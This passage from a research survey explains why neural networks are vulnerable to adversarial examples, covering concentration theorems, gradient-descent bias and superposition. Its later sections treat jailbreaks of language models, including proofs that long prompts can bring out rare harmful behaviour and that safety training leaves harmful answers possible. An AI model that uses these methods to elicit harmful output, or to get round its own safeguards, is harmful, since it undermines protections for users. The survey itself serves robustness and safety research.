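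These limits are too loose to explain the failures researchers see. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that on CIFAR-10, changes of up to a tenth of an image's length would fool any classifier on a quarter of images. Changes of 0.2% were enough to fool the adversarially trained network they tested, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary one. The theorem doesn't rule out a classifier 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images and was an average distance of 6.59 away, while the errors of a real network with a lower error rate were only 1.3 away.

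The cube and generator theorems also count any nearby change of label as an adversarial example, even when the new label is correct. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels points on a sphere by hemisphere. In high dimensions nearly every point is close to the equator, so a small push moves it into the other hemisphere, and a perfect classifier correctly changes its answer. Gilmer et al. and Mahloujifar et al. count only nearby points that the classifier mislabels.

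### When accuracy rules out robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but if η is at least 3/√d, the average of all d weak features has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03.

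An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, hardly affects the strong feature but can make the weak ones point the other way. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs.

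The 19% comes from the 5% of inputs where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features over the strong one on at least four-fifths of them. When an attacker reverses the weak features of a normal input, that input looks exactly like one of these exceptions with the opposite label. The classifier again follows the weak features, and is now wrong at least four times out of five. It is right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs that are normal, which is 19% of all inputs. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time, attacked or not.

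The theorem gives a possible reason why robust image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered photographs. If photographs resemble this task, the loss comes from the data and better training won't remove it. But poor training methods would also produce a loss, so the loss alone doesn't show that photographs resemble the task.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that robustness takes size. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant, written Lip(f), which is the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples, each with d input values, and its average squared error on them is below the noise level of the labels, σ², by an amount γ. Then, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

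Lip(f) ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

A model needs about n parameters to fit n labels. A model of that size must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d, where d is the input dimension, so tiny changes to the input can have large effects. Keeping the constant at a fixed size takes about nd parameters.

The law makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain some real noise, so σ² is above zero.
- The parameters aren't enormous, and a small change to them makes only a small change to the model.
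- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on most inputs: the probability that it differs from the average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

The proof starts from the fact that a smooth function is nearly constant on such inputs, so it can't easily fit random noise in the labels. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L².

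Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real data, calling the exercise highly speculative. Image data seems to have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. If MNIST has 15 to 150, the law predicts that a robust classifier needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks had become robust at 200,000 to three million. For ImageNet, which has 14 million larger images, the law predicts 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people were training for robustness had 100 million to a billion. These predictions ignore the law's constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) derives a version with explicit constants, and its guaranteed minimum includes a factor of 1/512, so the predictions could be far off.

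If anything, the law is evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits the data with about nd parameters, so a developer could in principle build a model that large. They also note that the law would not apply if training stopped before the model fit the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without the isoperimetry assumption, but like the original, it gives only a minimum size and doesn't guarantee that a model above it will be robust.

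### Robust classifiers that nobody could find

A robust classifier might exist but be infeasible to find. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They argue against the second explanation because, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly modest number of examples is enough to identify it under standard assumptions about the data, though the search may take exponentially long.

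To show that computation could be the obstacle, they constructed a task from random noise in d dimensions. The noise looks the same in almost every direction, but the two classes are far apart in a small hidden set of directions. Even in those directions, many of the averages an algorithm might compute are the same as for ordinary noise, so they don't reveal where the hidden directions are.

A simple linear classifier can learn this task, but small changes to the input cause it to make errors. Another classifier stays accurate even under large changes, but any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data (the "statistical query" model, which covers gradient descent) would need a number of queries that grows exponentially with d to find it. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later built a task that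 is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, so the result no longer depends on restricting algorithms to averages.

Both papers show that this kind of obstacle is possible, but they use tasks designed to be hard. They don't show that robust features are hidden in the same way in photographs or sentences. People recognise objects very reliably, which is some evidence that images are easier than these tasks, since a brain has limited computing power too.

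### Do real images meet the assumptions?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images | Usual limit on the attacker's change | Closest training images from different classes |
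|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the gap is more than twice the attacker's limit, so an attacker can't move an image even halfway to the nearest training image of another class.

Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated, there is always a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. If different classes are at least 2r apart, a change smaller than r leaves every input closest to its own class. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent. The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented isn't a counterexample, because its classes overlap.

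The measurements cover only the images in a dataset, but the proof concerns the complete classes, including every cat photograph that anyone might take. In high dimensions, samples from two classes can be far apart even when the classes touch. The hemispheres of a sphere touch all along the equator, yet among 10,000 random points on the 500-dimensional sphere that Gilmer and colleagues used, the closest two were 1.25 apart. By Yang and colleagues' measure, those hemispheres would also have appeared well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect robustness on the full distribution. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 limit sometimes produced a convincing picture of a different object, which is some evidence that the gap between recognisable pictures is narrower than the table suggests.

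Their training experiments are more persuasive evidence of where current methods fall short. The most robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods used to train them and improved accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images. So at least part of the trade-off comes from the training methods rather than the images.

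The concentration theorems may also fall short for a simpler reason. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the region of inputs a network assigns to that class. If those images all lie far from the region's boundary, a theorem about the whole region doesn't explain why attacks on them work.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an explanation that doesn't require the data to be spread out. If images occupy only a few of the available dimensions, many directions lead away from them, and a network can classify the images well but misclassify points just beside them. This fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that the images a network confidently assigns to a class spread across far more dimensions than real photographs of that class do.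 On this account, networks are vulnerable because they fail to learn what lies around the data, so a better learning method could in principle remove the weakness.

### How adversarial images affect people

Human vision is the main reason to think that a robust classifier of photographs is possible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are as robust as they seem. The researchers built adversarial images against ten networks, using a filter that imitates the blurring in the human eye, and showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. The changes were visible, shifting pixel values by up to 40 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

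People had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the originals or on images with the same pattern added upside down, so noise alone didn't explain the mistakes. When the picture showed neither of the two options, people chose the attack's target label more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally still saw the right object.

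Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and had to say which looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture was of an omelette. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 out of 255, they chose the version the attack was designed to favour 52% of the time. A neural network that the team hadn't used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with larger changes, but even at 16 out of 255 they made few mistakes when naming the object.

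So people do respond to some of the faint patterns that fool networks, but only slightly. The 52% figure comes from a question designed to give people no other basis for answering, and it doesn't mean the attack made anyone mistake an omelette for a cat.

Both teams built their attacks on networks and hoped they would also work on people, so their results have two possible explanations. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with enough time may be more robust than networks, perhaps because the brain has feedback connections that the networks they used lacked. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can compute without access to a brain. Veerabadran and colleagues support the second explanation by citing a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes some errors on noisy or natural inputs will have adversarial examples in high dimensions. People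 make such errors, so the argument would apply to them too.

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem applies to every classifier, including the human visual system. They had already noted that if people are robust, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many dimensions. People's weak response to the attacks in both experiments is some evidence that photographs don't come from such a generator, but it can't be decisive while people have been tested only on attacks designed for other classifiers.

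### What carries over to language models

The concentration theorems support the claim that every classifier with high-dimensional inputs has adversarial examples, but only when the data is spread out in the way the theorems assume. They don't support a claim about deep learning in particular, because the proofs hold for any classifier. The computational results come closer to showing that the training method is responsible, since they cover gradient descent, but they concern artificial tasks. None of this work addresses whether a model can safely keep a harmful ability that it has learned to withhold, or whether a system is secure when nobody can define "harmful".

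The theorem that comes closest to applying to text was proved by Mahloujifar and colleagues for inputs made of independent parts. If each text has 10,000 tokens drawn independently at random, and a model errs on 1% of texts, a standard inequality implies that at least half of all texts are within about 210 token changes of an error. But the tokens in real text depend heavily on each other, and a request with 210 altered tokens may no longer be the same request.

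A more basic problem is that the geometric theorems are about whether an error lies close to a typical input, while someone attempting a jailbreak can type anything and needs only one input that works. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has jailbreaks even if those inputs are far from typical ones. The more interesting case is a model with no failures at all, and the bounds that start from an error rate imply nothing about it. The law of robustness probably doesn't apply either, because it covers models that fit their training data more closely than the noise should allow, and a language model that sees most of its pretraining text only once is unlikely to do that.

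Concentration would matter more for how many harmless requests a cautious model has to refuse. Suppose harmful requests filled one hemisphere of the 10,000-dimensional sphere and harmless ones filled the other. A model that refused everything within 0.023 of a harmful request would then refuse 98% of the harmless ones. If the two kinds were well separated, the model could keep the same margin without refusing any harmless requests. None of these papers measures how well separated real chatbot requests are, though some harmless ones, such as questions about virology, clearly sit close to harmful ones.

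## Does the weakness come from how neural networks learn and store features?

People are much harder to fool than neural networks given the same photographs, so the cause may lie in how networks learn. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Networks may rely on patterns that people ignore, gradient descent may tend to produce fragile networks rather than robust ones, or networks may store so many features that they interfere with each other. More than one of these could be true, but they lead to different predictions about what would make a network robust.

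### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit non-robust features. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

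average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still agrees when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of ( min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ) > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but an adversary can make it misleading with small changes to the input. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features.

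To find out whether real photographs contain them, the team built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They picked a new label for each image at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored it under the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. In a second version, the new label depended on the true class, so every dog might be labeled "cat".

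| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a label that depends on the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that had learned what dogs look like from these images would label every real dog a cat. The network must have learned from the tiny alterations, which therefore contain patterns that help classify photographs.

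Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took an adversarially trained network and rebuilt each training image, starting from an unrelated photograph and adjusting it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the original. This kept the features the robust network used and made the rest uninformative. A new network trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way was fairly robust on normal test images, but one trained on images rebuilt with an ordinary network had almost no robustness. So ordinary training can produce a robust network if the data contains the right features, though this method still requires adversarial training to produce the first robust network.

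The paper reports objections from other researchers. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might also shift robust features slightly towards the new label, and found that this could give a network a small amount of accuracy in the random-label version. The objection is weaker against the other version, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the definition includes artificial cases, such as a feature made by adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks couldn't have learned to classify real photographs from features like that.

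Preetum Nakkiran's objection limits the theory more. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, so a network might still be open to attack even if every non-robust feature were removed from its data.

### Why gradient descent can miss a robust network

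Even when the data allows a robust network, training may not find it. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof assumes m training points in d dimensions, each at distance √d from the origin, nearly at right angles to the others, and labeled +1 or −1.

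The paper gives an example with d points, each on its own axis, split evenly between two labels. Two networks each have one neuron per training point, aimed at that point, and output exactly the right label for every point.

- In the robust network, each neuron has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1, where xⱼ is its training point. On a training point, the matching neuron outputs 1 and every other neuron is well below the level at which it would switch on. Flipping the answer takes a change of length at least √d/2.
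- In the fragile network, each neuron has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. The matching neuron again outputs 1, but all the others are exactly at the level where they switch on. To attack a positive point, one adds 4/d times every negative point. Each of the d/2 negative neurons then contributes −4/d, and the output falls from 1 to −1.

The attack on the fragile network has length 2√2, or about 2.8, regardless of the number of dimensions d. When d is 10,000, the points are 141 apart, and the robust network withstands any change shorter than 50.

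The fragile network has smaller weights and biases, and gradient descent tends towards small parameters. Earlier researchers had shown that under two common measures of error, once a network of this type classifies every training point correctly, further training in very small steps leads towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖², with yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

where θ is the list of all parameters and N(x) is the network's output. Strictly, training approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the best solution. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias, because nobody writes it into the training objective.

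Vardi and colleagues proved that every network meeting these conditions is fragile. A single change proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training points, applied with the right sign, makes the network misclassify all of them. If both labels are reasonably common, this change has length at most of order √(d/m), while a robust network for the same data can withstand changes of order √d. The theorem applies only when there are fewer training points than dimensions, but in experiments the same attack worked with up to d^1.5 points, or over 31,000 in 1,000 dimensions. Varying the width of the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

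That result covers only attacks on the training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new examples and much larger training sets. Their data forms k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to each other, with both labels common among the clusters. They proved that a trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but that a single change of length about √(d/k) fools it on nearly all of them. Again, a robust network exists, and fooling it takes a change of length more than √d/8. The trained network responds to the directions of all k clusters, as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can add up small effects from each. The robust network responds to only one cluster near any given example.

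Frei and colleagues also compared the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both are accurate on new examples, but fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier takes a larger change, of order √d. This comparison is the kind of evidence needed to show that gradient descent causes the weakness, but it uses synthetic data, and nearest-neighbour classifiers do poorly on real photographs.

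Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, showed that the same training method can also find the robust solution. They proved that, on similar clusters, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron point at the average of all the cluster centres with its label. They then labelled each training example with the number of its cluster instead of +1 or −1. With these finer labels, each neuron learned a single cluster, and the resulting two-way classifier withstood changes of order √d. A fragile network can also fit the finer labels perfectly, so the robustness here depended on the bias of gradient descent as well as on the labels.

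The proof assumes far more dimensions than clusters. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions, but a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions gave the same result. The team also divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained deeper networks on the two group labels or the ten original ones. Networks trained on the ten labels were better at telling the two groups apart under attack. Finer labels can only be part of a solution, though, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks learn all ten labels and still fail under attack.

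### More features than dimensions

The third explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space. Only m directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than m features has to let some of them overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition usually works because any one input contains only a few of the features.

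A case with three features in two dimensions shows how an attacker can use the overlap. Let the directions be

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's output is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network reads each feature by measuring how far h extends in that feature's direction:

reading 1 = a₁ + 0.71a₃
reading 2 = a₂ − 0.71a₃
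reading 3 = a₃ + 0.71a₁ − 0.71a₂

Suppose the network's task is to name the strongest feature. When only feature 3 is present, with strength 1, the readings are 0.71, −0.71 and 1, so the network correctly names feature 3. When features 1, 2 and 3 have strengths 0.9, 1.0 and 0, the readings are 0.90, 1.00 and −0.07, and the network correctly names feature 2. If an attacker then raises feature 3 to 0.1 without changing the other two, the readings become 0.97, 0.93 and 0.03, and the network names feature 1, even though feature 2 is still the strongest.

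How the features are arranged matters as much as how crowded they are. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), raising feature 3 would increase the first two readings equally and the answer would stay the same. With a third dimension, feature 3 could be perpendicular to the other two features and wouldn't affect their readings.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack for a simple network of this kind. To turn the answer from class j to class k, an attacker with a limited budget should change each feature i in proportion to

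vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

In the example above, this gives changes of 1, −1 and 1.41 in the three features, so the largest change is in the feature that is irrelevant to the choice between the other two.

They tested the formula on small networks that pass the evidence for each class through a narrow layer and then name the class with the most evidence. The right answer is easy to compute for any input, so they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing that answer. Standard gradient attacks closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. In a layer of two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

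*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) had already found a close link between superposition and vulnerability in a different small network, which was trained to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. The number of features stored per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability. This correlation could be misleading, because changing the data also changes the test inputs. But adversarial training on the same data reduced both vulnerability and superposition, which suggests that the link is real. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, probably because some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

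### Evidence from larger networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a realistic network, so researchers can't count them directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders approximated the layers of more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They also found that images from a strong attack activated about 351 autoencoder features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

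Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers that classify images. They could read the class directions from the network's weights, so this test didn't need an autoencoder. If attacks exploit overlap, an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car should also shift the scores for horse and ship, by amounts that depend on how the class directions overlap. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with pixel changes of at most 2/255.

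| Dimensions in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts in the other classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlations fit the theory well, but the last row counts against the view that superposition is the main cause. Widening the layer removed four-fifths of the overlap, yet the attacks still overturned most of the network's correct answers, about 80% at the narrowest width and 85% at the widest. The team concludes more narrowly that the vulnerability isn't just a side effect of having less capacity. Overlap in the final layer seems to affect the form of an attack much more than its chance of success. Features in earlier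 layers may also overlap, and that could still cause the vulnerability, but this experiment didn't measure it.

In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that the case for superposition in deep networks rests on indirect measures. An autoencoder's error might fall for reasons unrelated to the number of features, and Gorton and Lewis didn't test for these. The review also describes a 2025 study in which Bereska and colleagues used another indirect measure and found that the effective number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust. Bereska and colleagues interpret this to mean that whether the number rises or falls depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's size. Shi and colleagues accept that superposition causes vulnerability in controlled examples, but regard its importance in ordinary deep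 networks as unresolved.

### Why attacks transfer

All three explanations attribute transfer to something that separately trained networks share. If attacks exploit non-robust features, they should transfer between networks that learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, with labels that depended on the true class. Attacks built on a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

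The theorems about gradient descent give a more direct reason why attacks transfer between networks. The attack that Vardi and colleagues describe depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that training could produce from that data. Real attacks transfer less reliably, probably because networks trained on real data differ in ways that the theorem's simple setting rules out.

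Superposition can explain why attacks sometimes transfer well between networks and sometimes poorly. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks from different random starting points and tested attacks built on one against another. When the features in the data were independent, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. One network's arrangement may be a rotated copy of another's, but rotation leaves the overlaps between features unchanged, so the best attack is the same for both.

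The training data matters in each of these explanations, so transfer alone can't show which is right. Even the experiment with mislabelled images has a second interpretation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack adds traces of many useful features that overlap with its target, and that a new network can learn from those traces. The finding that jailbreaks transfer between language models with similar internal encodings is also compatible with all three explanations.

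### What would make a network more robust?

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one part of the process at a time. For each explanation, the table gives the expected result if it is the main cause.

| Change | Non-robust features | Bias of gradient descent | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Removing fragile patterns helps | Finer labels help | New correlations between features change which attacks work |
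| Training method | Only a method that penalises fragile patterns helps | A method with a different bias may find a robust network | Adversarial training reduces overlap |
| Width | Little effect | Little effect | Wider layers help if the number of features stays the same |
| Architecture | Little effect if the new design learns the same patterns | Unknown beyond one hidden layer | Matters if it changes how many features share each dimension |

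The predictions about data have the best support, because the rebuilt images and the finer labels each made networks more robust with no change to the training method. Width should be the most informative test, but the results conflict. It had a large effect in the small networks built to study superposition, almost none in the networks that Vardi and colleagues trained, and very little in the last layer of the vision transformers. For language models, Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that larger ones are only slightly more robust. They note that a larger model may also learn more features, which would leave it just as crowded. That may well be true, but then superposition is compatible with almost any effect of size unless someone can count the features.

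In another test of the theory, Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard regularisation technique that penalises large weights during training, in vision transformers without a narrow layer. The networks concentrated their activity in 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation between predicted and actual shifts rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This means the attacks matched the theory's predictions more closely, but it doesn't show that they became more successful.

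### Current practice or neural networks in general?

The proofs about gradient descent are evidence against the idea that neural networks are inherently fragile. For each of these tasks, the researchers wrote down the weights of a network that is both accurate and robust. The fragility comes from current practice, which combines coarse labels with a training method that favors small weights. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a task on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one and adversarial training finds the robust one. Nobody has written down such a network for photographs, so these findings offer hope for real tasks but don't show that robust networks exist for them.

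Superposition could make the weakness harder to eliminate. If a model has to store more features than it has dimensions, no training method can put them all at right angles. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a primary cause, the trade-off between capability and robustness is unavoidable. That seems too strong, because some overlap need not mean serious vulnerability, and their own adversarially trained networks did better than their amount of superposition would predict. A large enough network could also give each feature more room, which fits with Bubeck and Sellke's result that robustness requires a large network, though it is unclear whether anyone could afford a language model that large.

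None of these papers tests its explanation by attacking a language model. Superposition is the easiest explanation to extend to language models, because they have to share dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose between more than 128,000 tokens. But Stevinson and colleagues only conjecture that the same interference explains attacks on large models. The theorems about gradient descent are further from practice, because they assume a network with one hidden layer and training that continues long after every example is correct. Developers fine-tune very deep models and usually stop much earlier.

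The work on finer labels suggests testing whether a model's refusals become harder to break if it learns to identify the specific kind of harm before it declines. Refusal training often teaches something close to a two-way choice between answering and declining, and the requests a model should decline have little in common beyond being harmful. If models average over those requests as the networks in Li and colleagues' proof average over clusters, training with finer labels might help.

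## Are there impossibility proofs for language models?

The theorems about classifiers in general depend on how the data is distributed, which nobody knows for real text. Since 2023, several groups have avoided this problem by proving results about language models themselves, or about the filters that developers put around them. Whether these results apply to real chatbots depends mostly on each group's assumptions.

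### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a long enough prompt can bring out a bad behaviour that training has made rare but hasn't removed. They treat a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well-behaved and one badly behaved:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a text s, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good parts give to it, and α is the weight of the bad part. A model learns from many sources of text, some polite and some vicious, so one can describe the model as a weighted sum of those sources and sort them into a good part and a bad part. The parts needn't be separate pieces of the network.

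A prompt changes the weights. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad part become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part therefore makes the model behave more like the bad part. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.72) times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one. After 14 sentences, the combined factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the bad part has slightly better than even odds. If more safety training made the starting weight a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, the attacker would need 28 sentences, only twice as many.

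The number of sentences depends much more on how strongly each one favours the bad part:

| How many times likelier each sentence is under the bad part | Sentences for even odds, starting from one in a million | Sentences for even odds, starting from one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 145 | 290 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 2.72 (e) | 14 | 28 |
| 148 (e⁵) | 3 | 6 |

The formal theorem gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1. If the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

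(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

β is a lower limit on the average logarithm of the factor in the table's first column, over prompts that the bad part would generate. If α is one in a million, β is 1 and ε is 0.1, the length is about 18 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extended the proof to some common defences. If the developer has the model write n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is about seven for a thousand answers when β is 1. If the developer places instructions at the start of every conversation, the attacker also needs a longer prompt, and the added length is roughly proportional to the length of the instructions. In a long conversation, the model's polite replies make the attack harder because they are evidence for the good part.

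To test the theory, the team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly, then fed the copy's sentences to the original model. The theory predicted that the original would start to behave badly after about three sentences, and it roughly did. For the Llama models, the team estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30, a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and β at 5 to 20. But the behaviours they tested were agreeableness and attitudes to immigration. A model needs no special knowledge to be disagreeable, so the experiment isn't much evidence about whether a model can be made to give weapons instructions.

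They also estimated that β was five times larger in the safety-trained model than in its base model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem's assumption about β requires the model to have a bad part that keeps assigning the attacker's prompt a higher probability than the good part does, however long the prompt gets. People often leave this out when they summarise the theorem as "anything with non-zero probability can be elicited". Language models give every token some probability, so even a model trained only on nursery rhymes has a non-zero chance of writing any given text. (If it chose among 128,000 tokens at random, its chance of writing one particular text of 100 tokens would be about one in 10⁵¹¹.)

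That could fail for a chatbot. Developers can train a model on many conversations in which a user writes vicious things and the assistant stays polite, and the good part would then assign vicious prompts a fairly high probability. Suppose the first sentence favours the bad part by a factor of e, and the logarithm of the factor halves with each further sentence. The combined factor then never exceeds e², about 7.4, so a bad part that starts with a weight of one in a million never rises above about seven in a million. The proof still works if the effect of each further sentence fades slowly, but not if it fades this fast.

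### Harmful answers that training leaves possible

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by dividing the request rather than the model. They split it into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the attacker can change only the query, that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing any.

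If a concept has n possible answers, the model's response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, which one can picture as a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. A jailbreak moves that point into the zone where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. The proof relies on concentration of measure, as the theorems about classifiers do, and gives a probability of at least

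1 − D · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

that the attacker can succeed. Φ is the normal distribution function, ε is how far a change of wording can move the point, and a grows with the share of answers that are harmful. D measures how densely training packs models into the safest region, compared with an even spread. The probability concerns which model the training happens to produce, so it isn't the chance that a single attempt works.

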